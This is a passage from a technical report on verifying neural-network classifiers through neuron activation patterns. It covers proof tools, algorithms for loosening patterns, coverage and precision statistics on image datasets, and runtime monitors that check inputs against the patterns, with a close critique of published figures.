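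For each of the 22, they started from all the neuron states of one image and dropped those that were unnecessary for the proof. If even the full list did not force the class, they added the condition that the class has the highest score. The scores are linear within such a region, so this condition only adds flat boundaries, but it also makes the conclusion part of the region's definition. Finding a closed pattern took 2.5 hours on average because the search calls Reluplex repeatedly.

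The proofs for the decision-tree patterns took three minutes on average. They were faster because the researchers verified only the layers from the pattern onwards. This shortcut can fail to prove a guarantee that is true, as with the pattern "c on".

Two of the published follower counts are hard to believe. The paper lists 19,962 followers for a pattern that forces 0 and 18,735 for one that forces 1, but MNIST has only about 6,000 training images of each digit. A network that gave those classes to so many images would misclassify most of them.

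Reluplex also found counterexamples to some candidate patterns. Many of these images keep the shape of the original digit but get a different class, so they point to real weaknesses in the network. When a proof failed, Gopinath and colleagues narrowed the pattern by also fixing every other neuron in the layer that had the same state for all the training inputs following the pattern, which excludes none of those inputs. If the proof still failed, they fixed the whole layer to the states produced by one input, and if that failed too, they discarded the pattern.

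Their best-known pattern is the fifth-layer pattern for "no turn needed" in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. The count of 109,417 inputs applies to the pattern as the decision tree produced it, before refinement. Reluplex completed the proof in five minutes, but only after the researchers had refined the pattern by fixing 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

### What Prophecy proves

The Prophecy tool automates this process, with Marabou as its verifier. Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated it at a software engineering conference in April 2026. For a given class, it selects the rule that the most training inputs satisfy, whichever layer the rule comes from, and calls these its supporting inputs. It then records the smallest and largest value of every pixel and of every neuron in the rule's layer across the supporting inputs. The proof proceeds in up to three rounds:

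1. Each pixel and each neuron in the layer must stay within its recorded range.
2. The pixels keep their ranges, but the neurons in the layer must take exactly the values produced by one supporting input.
3. The pixels must also equal those of that one input.

In each round, Marabou searches for an input that gives another class a higher score than the pattern's class. Prophecy moves to the next round if any query has a solution or times out.

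The first round usually searches a region smaller than the rule's entire region, although Gopinath and colleagues describe it as an attempt to prove the rule on all of it. For example, two inputs support the rule "a on, b off" on the four-neuron network in the data from which the decision tree learned it, (0, −1) and (1, −1). The recorded ranges are 0 to 1 for x₁ and exactly −1 for x₂, so the first round covers only the line segment between the two inputs. The rule forces class 1 on an unbounded wedge, which includes (5, −5).

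With thousands of supporting images, the pixel ranges restrict the search much less. Most pixels near the centre will probably be black in some images and white in others, while those at the edges stay black. The ranges therefore still contain a vast number of images, including many that don't look like any digit. A successful first round is thus a much stronger result than local robustness around one image, but weaker than an unrestricted guarantee.

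The second round, by contrast, proves almost nothing. The scores depend on the input only through the values in the rule's layer, so an input that produces the same values there as a supporting input must also get the same scores and the same class. The query therefore cannot have a solution, whatever the rule is. Gopinath and colleagues note that the third round is certain to succeed, but so is the second. A final result of "proved" is informative only if it came from the first round.

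Both published MNIST examples are first-round results. For the digit 5, Marabou ruled out all nine other digits in 15 seconds. The inequality in the paper's printed formula is reversed, which would mean that every other digit beats 5, but the paper describes the query correctly elsewhere.

The speed is expected, because this rule almost amounts to "5 has the highest score". The network has two convolutional layers with pooling, a dense layer of 32 neurons and a final layer of ten neurons, which the rule constrains. Because these ten neurons come last, they are almost certainly the digit scores, so only the query about the digit 9 could need more than a comparison of two numbers. The proof is correct, but it reveals little about how the network recognises a 5.

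Prophecy is likely to produce such results because it selects the rules with the most supporting inputs, and those rules tend to be close to the output. A user who wants a more informative proof has to limit the tool to an earlier layer.

The rule for 2 is of that kind, since it fixes 15 of the 32 neurons in the layer before the scores. In the first round, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. Each digit's score is a single weighted sum of these 32 neurons, so the check should have been easy if their recorded ranges alone had ruled out 0, 1 and 3. Marabou presumably had to work out whether any image within the pixel ranges could produce neuron values that favor 0, 1 or 3 over 2, which means reasoning through both convolutional layers. It is still unknown whether an image that satisfies the rule can be classified as a 0, 1 or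 3.

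## Loosening a pattern without losing the proof

Marabou proved the class guarantee for the digit 1 using a pattern that fixes 745 neurons, but about one in six test images of a 1 does not follow that pattern. Fixing fewer neurons would admit more images but could also admit counterexamples. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng et al., conference version May 2025) describes three algorithms that look for neurons a pattern can leave unfixed without losing the guarantee.

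### Neurons that the proof does not need

The counting method fixes every neuron on which enough training inputs agree, whether or not a proof depends on it. Suppose the training inputs of class 1 on the four-neuron network are (1, −1) and (5, −5). Both switch a and c on and b and d off, so the mined pattern is (on, off, on, off). But "c on" is enough to force class 1, and so is "a on, b off", because c then equals 0.5a. The unnecessary marks exclude inputs such as (1, 0), which the network puts in class 1 but which switches b on.

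Freeing a neuron means changing its mark to "either", which makes the pattern coarser. A guarantee for a coarse pattern also holds for every finer one, so freeing neurons can remove a guarantee but never create one. A pattern is minimal if it has the guarantee and no strictly coarser pattern does.

One mined pattern can contain several minimal ones. Here "c on" is minimal because freeing c leaves nothing fixed. "a on, b off" is also minimal, because if b is free, (4, 3) follows the pattern and gets class 2, and if a is free, (−1, −1) follows it and the scores tie. "c on" is more useful because it covers more inputs. Every input that follows "a on, b off" also switches c on, while (1, 0) follows only "c on".

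In the preprint, Geng and colleagues defined a minimal pattern as one with the fewest fixed neurons, which would leave only "c on". The conference version uses the weaker definition above. Finding the fewest takes much more computation, because the preprint's method tries each neuron alone, then every pair, and so on, which can take almost 2ⁿ verifier calls for n neurons.

Some marks are redundant. In "a on, c on, d off", the marks on a and d exclude nothing, because c can only be on when a is on and d is off. The number of freed neurons is therefore a poor guide to how much the region grows.

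### Coarsen: one neuron at a time

Coarsen first verifies the mined pattern and stops if that fails. It then frees the fixed neurons one at a time, running the verifier after each change and restoring that neuron's mark if the proof fails.

One pass through the fixed neurons is enough. If freeing a neuron partway through admits a counterexample, freeing it from the final pattern would admit the same one, because the final pattern is at least as coarse as the earlier one. The pass takes about one verifier call per fixed neuron.

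The result depends on the order in which the neurons are considered. Starting from (on, off, on, off), the order a, b, c, d leaves "c on", while c, d, a, b leaves "a on, b off". The preprint reports that neurons in deeper layers were more likely to be necessary.

This argument assumes that the verifier always reaches an answer. In the conference version's experiments, Marabou had five minutes per query, and Coarsen kept a neuron fixed if the time ran out. The proof may not need that neuron, so the final pattern may not be minimal. Its guarantee still holds, because Coarsen only keeps changes that Marabou has proved safe. Geng and colleagues do not report how many neurons stayed fixed because of timeouts.

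### StochCoarsen: random groups

StochCoarsen makes fewer verifier calls by freeing many neurons at once. It keeps each fixed neuron with probability θ and frees the rest. If the verifier proves the new pattern, the algorithm continues from there, and otherwise it draws again.

The choice of θ is a compromise. A value near 1 frees few neurons per draw, while a lower value makes more proofs fail. Suppose the proof needs s particular neurons out of n. A draw keeps all of them with probability θˢ, so a success takes 1/θˢ draws on average. Each success leaves a share of about θ of the unnecessary neurons, so removing them takes roughly log n / log(1/θ) successes. Multiplying the two gives

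calls ≈ (1/θˢ) × log n / log(1/θ).

Writing θ as e⁻ᵗ turns this into eˢᵗ × log n / t, which is smallest at t = 1/s, so the best rate is θ = e^(−1/s). Each draw then succeeds with probability 1/e, about 37%, and the total is about e × s × log n calls. The proof follows one that Liang, Tripp and Naik published in 2011 for abstractions in program analysis. Since nobody knows s in advance, the algorithm lowers θ after a success and raises it after a failure to move the success rate toward 37%.

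The formula does not explain how well StochCoarsen performed. For the digit 0, with n = 751 and s = 480 (the number of neurons that Coarsen left fixed), it gives about 8,600 calls, over ten times as many as Coarsen needs. StochCoarsen reduced the number of fixed neurons to 532 in 33 calls. If the proof needed one particular set of 480 neurons, freeing a single random neuron would succeed only 36% of the time, and 33 calls would free about a dozen neurons instead of 219. Freeing several at a time would do even worse. This suggests that many different sets of neurons can support the proof.

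StochCoarsen stops at a target size without checking whether each remaining neuron is necessary. Its patterns have a proof but may not be minimal.

### OptAdvPrune: learning from adversarial examples

OptAdvPrune starts from counterexamples instead of proofs. It generates them with two standard attacks, Projected Gradient Descent and Carlini–Wagner, which adjust an image until the network classifies it differently. It then compares the neuron states of each adversarial example with the mined pattern, keeps the pattern's mark on every neuron where they differ, and frees the other neurons.

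If the mined pattern has the class guarantee, every counterexample differs from it somewhere. Keeping the parts of the pattern where each possible counterexample differs would preserve the guarantee. A pattern loosened using a finite sample is only certain to exclude the examples in that sample, so the verifier still has to check it. If the proof fails, the algorithm can collect more adversarial examples and try again.

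Suppose the attack on the four-neuron network finds (4, 3), which switches a, b and d on and c off. These states differ from (on, off, on, off) at b, c and d, so the new pattern is "b off, c on, d off". This pattern forces class 1, but it fixes three neurons when one would be enough, and it still excludes (1, 0).

Geng and colleagues call the neurons that OptAdvPrune looks for "essential". Their written definition covers only neurons that every minimal pattern fixes, but their formula includes any neuron that at least one minimal pattern fixes. In the four-neuron network, a, b and c satisfy the formula, but no neuron meets the written definition.

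They also describe the algorithm's output as an upper bound on the set of essential neurons, but a finite sample doesn't guarantee this. In the example above, the output misses neuron a. On a breast-cancer network, OptAdvPrune kept 61 neurons for one class, including only 25 of the 31 that Coarsen kept. Timeouts could account for some of the other six.

### Results on MNIST and breast-cancer data

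The MNIST experiments use the network with four layers of 256 neurons and patterns mined at δ = 0.99. The percentages are test coverage, the share of a digit's test images that follow its pattern.

| Method | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 751 fixed, 71.5% | 745 fixed, 70.1% | 712 fixed, 75.2% |
| Coarsen | 480 fixed, 751 calls, 98.8% | 491 fixed, 745 calls, 98.6% | 506 fixed, 712 calls, 97.5% |
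| StochCoarsen | 532 fixed, 33 calls, 93.0% | 559 fixed, 27 calls, 93.7% | 562 fixed, 25 calls, 93.6% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 fixed, 15 calls, 81.3% | 630 fixed, 18 calls, 85.5% | 699 fixed, 21 calls, 84.1% |

StochCoarsen's coverage is four to six percentage points lower than Coarsen's, but it needs less than 5% of the calls. If every call took five minutes, Coarsen would take 63 hours on the digit 0 and StochCoarsen less than three. OptAdvPrune makes only a few calls fewer than StochCoarsen and gains much less coverage.

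Raising the agreement threshold also frees neurons, but it can free ones that the proof depends on, which Coarsen never does. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, the pattern for 0 at δ = 1.0 covers 98.7% of the test images, almost the same share as Coarsen's pattern, but every pair of patterns at that threshold is ambiguous.

Coarsen's pattern for 0 also describes more than the network's output. It fixes 480 neurons, and the last hidden layer has only 256, so at least 224 of the fixed neurons are in earlier layers.

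The breast-cancer network has four layers of 32 neurons and separates two classes. Coarsen cut the number of fixed neurons in the two classes' patterns from 102 and 93 to 31 and 32, and test coverage rose from about 81% and 80% to 95% and 94%. Coverage could rise little further, because every case that follows a proved pattern gets that pattern's class, and the network classifies only 95.6% of test cases correctly. StochCoarsen reached about 92% coverage for both classes with 47 and 41 calls. OptAdvPrune reached 89% and 87% with one call for the first class and three for the second.

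### How much larger the regions become

Geng and colleagues also estimate the volume of each pattern region. They pick a training image roughly in the middle of those that follow the pattern. They then raise and lower the value of one pixel at a time until the image stops following the pattern, and multiply the resulting ranges to get the volume of a box. For the digit 0, the box for Coarsen's pattern has about 10⁸ times the volume of the box for the mined pattern. The factor is 10⁶ for the digit 1 and 10⁹ for the digit 4.

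These numbers are large mainly because an MNIST image has 784 pixels. A box that is 2.4% wider in every pixel dimension has about 10⁸ times the volume.

The box also only roughly approximates the region, because the method never changes two pixels together. For example, in the four-neuron network with both inputs limited to between −2 and 2, the box for the pattern "c on" built from (1, 0) runs from 0 to 2 in x₁ and from −2 to about 0.43 in x₂. It contains (0.1, 0.4), even though that input switches c off.

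The reported factors also differ between versions. For the breast-cancer network, the conference paper gives 10⁵ for both classes, while the preprint gives about 58,000 and 3,000.

The areas reported for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network are easier to interpret. In the preprint, loosening raised the covered share of the "weak left" region by about a quarter, from 26.36% to 32.43%. For the same kind of encounter, the conference version reports that coverage more than doubled, from 21.37% to 54.43% of "the total area".

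### VGG-19: patterns without proofs

The researchers also ran OptAdvPrune on the 8,192 fully connected neurons of VGG-19, using five classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network was too large for their tools, so they did not verify any of the resulting patterns.

The patterns changed little. For box turtles, the number of fixed neurons fell from 1,978 to 1,863 and test coverage stayed at 39.4%. Reported coverage fell for two classes, from 29.2% to 25.7% for acorn squash and from 33.8% to 23.1% for confectionery. Freeing neurons cannot lower coverage, since every image that followed the old pattern also follows the new one. Either some of these figures are wrong or the new patterns are not looser versions of the mined ones.

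Gradient Search, which selects neurons using local gradients, gave a much coarser pattern for Labrador retrievers that fixes 572 neurons and covers 87.0% of the test images. But coverage means little without a proof, because a pattern that fixes no neurons covers 100%.

As further evidence, Geng and colleagues took correctly classified images that follow the pattern for their class and made 100 adversarial examples from each. None of these examples followed the mined pattern or the loosened one. This is weak evidence for the loosened patterns, because OptAdvPrune had chosen their neurons using the same two attacks that produced the examples.

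### Which inputs and digits the proofs cover

The MNIST coverage figures count as verified coverage only if the proofs apply to every valid image that follows the pattern, not just those within a ball around a reference image. The conference version defines only this unrestricted guarantee and mentions balls on MNIST only as a comparison. The preprint counts either kind of guarantee as success, but gives no radius or reference image for MNIST. The proofs are therefore probably unrestricted, like the 2023 proof for the digit 1, although neither version says so explicitly.

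The evidence is convincing only for the digits 0, 1 and 4. The conference paper's appendix lists results for the other seven, but for six of those, the Coarsen and StochCoarsen figures exactly match those for 0, 1 or 4. According to the preprint, the experiments focused on 0, 1 and 4 because the other digits timed out or failed verification. The 2023 counterexample to the pattern for 9 supports this explanation. Unless it was a false alarm, it also refutes every looser version of that pattern, yet the appendix lists one with 97.5% coverage.

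The starting coverage is also uncertain. For the same network and δ, *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports higher test coverage for the mined patterns:

| Digit | 2023 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 71.5% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 78.0% | 75.2% |

The earlier figures are more credible because they come from published image counts, such as 959 of 1,135 for the digit 1. The later figures do not match any whole number of images in the full test set. For the digit 0, for example, the paper gives 71.51%, but 700 of the 980 test images would be 71.43% and 701 would be 71.53%. With the 2023 baseline, Coarsen's gain for the digit 1 is 14 percentage points instead of 28.

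### When to check for ambiguity again

Loosening enlarges pattern regions, so two patterns that shared no inputs before may share some afterwards. The pair needs a new check for ambiguity if either pattern's class guarantee is missing or holds only within a ball. Class guarantees for both patterns over the same set of inputs rule out ambiguity without a new check.

Suppose only the patterns for 0, 1 and 4 have been loosened, with unrestricted guarantees, and the other seven remain as mined at δ = 0.99. The guarantees rule out ambiguity in the three pairs among 0, 1 and 4. The 21 pairs among the other digits are unchanged, so the 2023 proofs still apply to them. The 21 pairs that combine a loosened pattern with an unchanged one need a new check, which is quick when some neuron is still on in one pattern and off in the other. Coarsen could run this check each time it frees a neuron, and restore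 the mark if the pattern has become ambiguous with another class's pattern.

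## Measuring coverage and precision on image datasets

A class guarantee matters in practice only if real images follow the pattern. The proof does not show how many do, so researchers have to count them on test images that were not used to build the patterns.

### Three ratios

Take the pattern for class i. Let T be the number of test images labelled i, F the number of test images that follow the pattern, and B the number that do both. Then

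coverage = B / T

precision = B / F.

Coverage is what statisticians call recall. Verified coverage equals coverage if a verifier has proved the class guarantee for every valid image, and is zero otherwise. If the proof holds only in part of the input space, B should count only images in that part. For a whole dataset, coverage is the sum of B over all classes divided by the total number of test images. In this report, an intruder is an image that follows the pattern of class i but has another label.

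The pattern "a on, b off" in the four-neuron network has a class guarantee for class 1. Suppose there are six test inputs, and the network assigns them all to class 1.

| Input | Label | Follows "a on, b off" | Locally robust at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | yes | yes |
| (5, −5) | 1 | yes | yes |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | no | yes |
| (2, 0) | 1 | no | yes |
| (0, −1) | 2 | yes | yes |

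Three of the five inputs labelled 1 follow the pattern, so coverage is 60%. Three of the four inputs that follow the pattern are labelled 1, so precision is 75%. The fourth, (0, −1), has a different label, but it doesn't violate the guarantee, which is only that the network assigns class 1 to every input that follows the pattern. Either the network misclassifies this input or its label is wrong.

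The same reasoning applies to any pattern with a guarantee. Its precision is the network's accuracy on the images that follow it, and its verified coverage cannot exceed the share of the class that the network classifies correctly. A pattern without a guarantee can have 100% precision on the test set and still have counterexamples elsewhere.

### Certified accuracy

Work on local robustness uses a different score, certified accuracy at radius ε. This is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof of local robustness at ε. The score requires correct classification because such a proof shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity. For example, the network assigns the same wrong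 class to the input (0, −1) and every other point in its ball.

Certified accuracy in the example is four out of six, or 67%. Certified accuracy and coverage don't limit each other, because each can count inputs that the other leaves out. The inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) count towards certified accuracy but not coverage. The input (0.1, −0.1) counts only towards coverage, because it follows the pattern but the class scores tie somewhere within distance 0.2 of it.

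Certified accuracy requires a separate proof for a ball around each test image, whereas verified coverage relies on one proof per class, which can be finished before the test images are seen. The 40% that α,β-CROWN reached on the 500-neuron MNIST network is a certified accuracy. Geng and colleagues report that balls of radius 0.2 fixed in advance around known images cover none of the MNIST test images. Both results can hold because a ball around a test image always contains that image.

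### Totals for MNIST

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* counts followers and intruders separately for each digit. Adding up the ten digits gives totals for all 10,000 test images.

| δ | Images following their own digit's pattern | Intruders | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9,749 | 208 | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 29.2% | 99.97% |
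| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 7.8% | 100% |

At δ = 1.0, an image that follows several patterns counts more than once. At the lower thresholds, each image counts at most once because the patterns are unambiguous. So at δ = 0.99, 2,161 images (21.6%) follow no pattern.

Lowering δ removes intruders but also images of the right digit, and the number of those images lost per intruder rises quickly. Going from 1.0 to 0.99 removes 184 intruders and loses 1,934 images of the right digit, about 11 for each intruder. Going from 0.99 to 0.95 loses more than 200 per intruder, and the last step loses 2,146 to remove one intruder. On these figures, there is little reason to go below 0.99 on MNIST unless the class guarantee fails at that value.

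Precision, unlike coverage, also depends on how common each class is. At δ = 1.0, the pattern for 5 covers 98.0% of the 5s and has 32 intruders among the 9,108 other images, giving a precision of 96.5%. If only 1% of the images were 5s, instead of about 9%, the same pattern would have a precision of about 74%, because there would be far fewer 5s for roughly the same number of intruders. Precision measured on a balanced test set may therefore be too high an estimate for a class that is rare in use.

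### The 84% in the abstract

The abstract of *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* says that the method can verify a large region "while still recalling 84% of the data on MNIST", but that figure is the coverage for the digit 1 alone. At δ = 0.99, 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84.5%) follow the pattern for that digit, the highest coverage of the ten digits. Coverage is 82.1% for the digit 9, between 75.8% and 79.1% for seven others, and 71.5% for the digit 8.

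The digit 1 is also the only digit for which the paper reports a class guarantee over the whole input space, so verified coverage of the full test set is 959 of 10,000 images, or 9.6%. The proofs for other digits apply only inside balls around single images, so they add at most the few test images in those balls. If the later proofs for the loosened patterns of 0, 1 and 4 also hold over the whole input space, the total rises to 3,044 images, or about 30%.

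One of the paper's figures seems to contradict its counts. It shows a test image labelled 7 as a case where the verified pattern for 1 disagrees with the label, but no image of another digit follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99, the threshold used in the proof. Eight do at δ = 1.0. The similar images in the appendix come from that threshold, so this one probably does too, in which case the pattern it follows is not the verified one.

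### Single rules from Prophecy

Gopinath and colleagues report precision and recall for single Prophecy rules on held-out MNIST images. The rule for the digit 2, on the layer before the scores, has 94.7% precision and 18.4% recall. The rule for the digit 5, on the final ten neurons, has 100% precision and 78.2% recall.

Recall here is almost the same as coverage, but its denominator excludes misclassified images of the digit because the rules target correctly classified images.

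The class patterns at δ = 0.99 cover 76.7% of the 2s and 75.9% of the 5s, with precisions of 99.5% and 99.9%. For the digit 5, the two methods look about equal. For the digit 2, the class pattern covers about four times as much, but this comparison is unfair to Prophecy, which can have many rules for one digit. Using their combined coverage would be fairer, but the published example gives only single rules. The two methods were also tested on different networks.

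Neither recall figure is a verified coverage. The proof for the digit 2 is incomplete, and the one for the digit 5 covers only the ranges recorded from 4,332 training images. Some test images that satisfy the rule will fall outside those ranges, but a rough upper limit on their share can be calculated. If a new image comes from the same source as the 4,332, each of the 4,333 images is equally likely to be the brightest at a given pixel, so the chance that the new image exceeds the recorded maximum there is at most 1/4,333. The chance that it does so at any of the 784 pixels is therefore at most 18%. Hardly any image can fall below a recorded minimum, since nearly every pixel is presumably black in at least one training image. The ranges for the ten neurons add at most another 0.5%. Verified coverage for the digit 5 is probably between 64% and 78%.

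### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For harder datasets, the main papers on class patterns leave most of the figures out.

| Dataset and network | Coverage | Precision | Unrestricted class guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons, δ = 0.99 | 78.2% | 99.7% | reported for digit 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,568 neurons | not reported | not reported | none reported |
| ImageNet, VGG-19, five classes | 29% to 40% | not reported | not attempted |

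The counterexamples in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* limit the possible verified coverage on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images for each of its ten classes. At δ = 0.99, seven class patterns have a counterexample, so their verified coverage is zero. The other three, for birds, deer and dogs, could cover at most 30% of the test set, and only if they all have guarantees and cover every image of their class. At δ = 0.90, four patterns still have counterexamples, so the limit is 60%, but the patterns at this δ are finer and cover fewer images. Both limits assume that none of the counterexamples is a false alarm.

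The ImageNet figures are for the patterns mined from VGG-19, before any loosening, such as coverage of 39.6% for Labrador retrievers and 31.5% for stone walls. Geng and colleagues describe about 350 test images per class. ImageNet's official validation and test sets together have only 150 per class, so some of the 350 must come from its training set, and the pretrained network had probably learned from them. Coverage of images new to the network could be lower.

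Prophecy's largest test so far involves CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues used 497 images of cars and trucks, 97 of which CLIP had misclassified, and recorded 263,168 activation values for each image. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies an image correctly. The rule for correct classifications uses six activation values and has a test precision of 67.0% and a recall of 69.0%. The rule for misclassifications has a precision of 36.4% and a recall of 8.2%. The researchers consider the rules promising.

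The published percentages fit a test set of 100 images that CLIP got right and 49 that it got wrong. On that set, a rule that predicted "right" for every image would have a precision of 67.1%, at least as high as the learned rule's. The rule for "wrong" is correct for 4 of the 11 images that satisfy it, barely better than chance, since 33% of all the test images are wrong. With so many values and so few images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that separate the training images by accident. The baseline is much lower on MNIST, where a rule that assigned every image to the digit 5 would have a precision of only 9%.

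Recent work on provable properties mostly doesn't measure coverage or precision. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for small parts of a network with provable guarantees, uses CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign images. Its robustness experiments on CIFAR-10 use 100 batches, each with three correctly classified test images from one class. Results on at most 300 images selected this way cannot show what share of a class a proof covers.

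Coverage can also refer to volume. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) search for boxes that fill most of the region of inputs to which a network gives a chosen answer. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, their 15 boxes cover 90.5% of that region's volume, and about 0.06% of the boxes' volume lies outside it. These figures are statistical estimates, not proofs. The researchers left out MNIST and CIFAR-10 because they consider regions of pixel values less meaningful for safety. Volume would also be a poor measure of coverage for those datasets, since images that look like noise take up nearly all of the volume of the image space.

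### How far chance could change the figures

A test set is a sample, so its coverage differs somewhat from the coverage of all images of the same kind. If the images are independent, the usual 95% interval for a coverage p measured on n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the digit 1, with p = 0.845 and n = 1,135, this gives a margin of ±2.1 percentage points, or 82.4% to 86.6%. The margin is ±2.8 points for the digit 8 and ±0.8 for the whole test set at δ = 0.99. The 13-point gap between the digits 1 and 8 is therefore real. On VGG-19, with about 350 images per class, the margin is about ±5 points, which is too wide to rank most of the five classes. The true margins for MNIST are probably somewhat larger, because the same people wrote many of the digits, and one person's 8s are likely to follow or miss the pattern together.

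These margins can also help identify errors in published figures. Geng and colleagues report that the mined pattern for the digit 1 covers 75.0% of the training images, with a margin of about one point, but the 2023 counts give 84.5% on the test set. A pattern should not fit new images nine points better than the images it was built from. Their appendix lists a training coverage of 86.0% for a pattern with the same number of fixed neurons, labeled as the digit 3. That figure probably belongs to the digit 1, and 75.0% is probably a misprint.

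The formula fails when the count is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. At δ = 0.99, none of the 8,865 test images of other digits follows the pattern for 1. If a share q of all such images followed it, the chance of seeing none in the test set would be (1 − q)⁸⁸⁶⁵, which falls to 5% at q = 0.034%. So with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of images of other digits follow the pattern. Showing that the share is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 such images, none of which follows the pattern.

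Marzari and colleagues use the same calculation in reverse to decide how many samples they need. To show that at least a share R of a box is correct, with a probability of error α, they require

n = ln α / ln R

random points from the box, all of which must get the right answer. For R = 99.5% and α = 0.1%, this comes to 1,379 points.

All of these intervals are for a fixed trained network. Retraining from a different random starting point would give different neurons and patterns, and probably a different coverage. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that certified robustness varies greatly between such runs. Coverage may too, and the MNIST figures above come from a single trained network.

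### Choosing the threshold

The intervals are valid only if the pattern was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. If someone lowers δ in small steps until no intruders from the test set remain, the count is zero because the search stopped there, so it is not evidence that intruders are rare among new images. Choosing the threshold with the best combination of coverage and precision on the test set causes a milder form of the same problem, because its advantage over the other thresholds is partly luck.

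A simple remedy is to divide the training images, for example by building the patterns from 50,000 of MNIST's 60,000, choosing δ on the other 10,000, and counting followers in the test set once at the end. If one has already compared a few thresholds on the test set, a stricter confidence level can compensate. For four thresholds, dividing the 5% error probability by four raises the limit on intruders for the digit 1 from 0.034% to 0.049%.

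*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* reports test counts at four thresholds but does not describe a separate dataset for choosing between them. This probably has little effect on its coverage figures, because the counts differ between thresholds by far more than chance could explain.

A proof is valid however δ was chosen, so the class guarantee is unaffected. One could therefore start at δ = 1.0 and lower it until the verifier succeeds. This uses no test images, so the coverage and precision measured afterwards would still be fair estimates.

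## Checking live inputs against the patterns

A class guarantee covers an input only if the input follows the pattern, so the proof helps in use only if someone checks each new input. A program that does this is a monitor. It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and note the predicted class.
2. Record the states of the neurons that the pattern fixes. The network has just computed them, so this needs no second run.
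3. Compare these states with the pattern of the predicted class.
4. Accept the prediction if every state matches. Otherwise reject it, or pass it on with a warning.

By step 4 the monitor already has the predicted class. The guarantee adds that every other input that follows the pattern gets the same class, so any change to the input that alters its class also stops it from matching the pattern.

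Suppose the pattern for class 1 on the four-neuron network is "c on", which forces class 1. The monitor accepts the prediction at (5, −5), where c is on. At (2, 1) the scores tie, and a network that breaks ties by choosing the lowest class number predicts class 1. But c is off there, so the monitor rejects the prediction.

The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave an MNIST classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95 for about 4,000 of them.

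A monitor that uses one mined pattern per class raises many alarms. At δ = 0.99, 21.6% of MNIST test images follow no class pattern, so the monitor would reject at least that share. Most monitors designed for live use instead store many patterns or value ranges per class.

### Storing the patterns seen in training

Cheng and colleagues' 2018 monitor stores, for each class, the set of on/off patterns that correctly classified training images produce in one late layer. It raises an alarm if a live input's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

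The sets are stored as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test one neuron at a time and merge branches with the same outcome. A lookup tests each neuron at most once, however many patterns the diagram holds.

Exact matching is strict, so Cheng and colleagues widen the sets to include patterns within a chosen Hamming distance, the number of neurons at which two patterns differ. If a three-neuron layer has the stored pattern (off, off, on), a distance of 1 adds (on, off, on), (off, on, on) and (off, off, off). In a 40-neuron layer, a set with one stored pattern grows to 41 patterns at distance 1 and 821 at distance 2.

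They tested this on an MNIST network whose last hidden layer has 40 neurons. The network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 validation images. Their percentages correspond to the following counts, where a false alarm is an alarm on a correctly classified image.

| Distance allowed | Alarms | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
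| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that at distance 2 the monitor raises no alarm for 99.4% of images, and nearly a third of its alarms correspond to real errors. But it misses 84% of the errors.

Widening lost fewer detected errors in a second test, on German traffic signs, where the monitor covered only the stop sign and read a quarter of an 84-neuron layer. The reported percentages fit a set of 240 images, on which going from distance 0 to distance 3 cut the alarms from 79 to 11 but the errors among them only from 8 to 6. These counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about other signs.

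Decision diagrams can also grow too large. Henzinger and colleagues tried to build one for a full layer of 84 neurons and ran out of their 8 gigabytes of memory. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a later variant that keeps the patterns in plain arrays and counts the differences on a graphics processor.

### Boxes around clusters of values

The monitor in *Outside the Box* (2019) uses boxes around clusters of each class's neuron values instead of on/off patterns. It accepts a live input if the input's neuron values lie in any box of the predicted class. If the monitor covers several layers, the input must pass this check at every one.

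To test their monitor, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. With five known and five unknown MNIST digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove every false alarm. They determined that figure from the test results, so new images might need a larger margin. In another experiment, they also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes. This removed the false alarms by construction, but often barely changed how many unfamiliar images the monitor detected. More training data may therefore reduce false alarms with little loss of detection. Checking an input took less than a millisecond.

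A proof can also assume that neuron values stay inside a box. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a method that records the range of each neuron in a late layer, adds a small margin, and uses a verifier to check whether any values in the resulting box lead to an unsafe output. As with other proofs that start at a late layer, the verifier analyses only the layers after that one. The proof does not cover an image whose values fall outside the box, so the monitor has to check every image.

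### Preventing alarms over small changes

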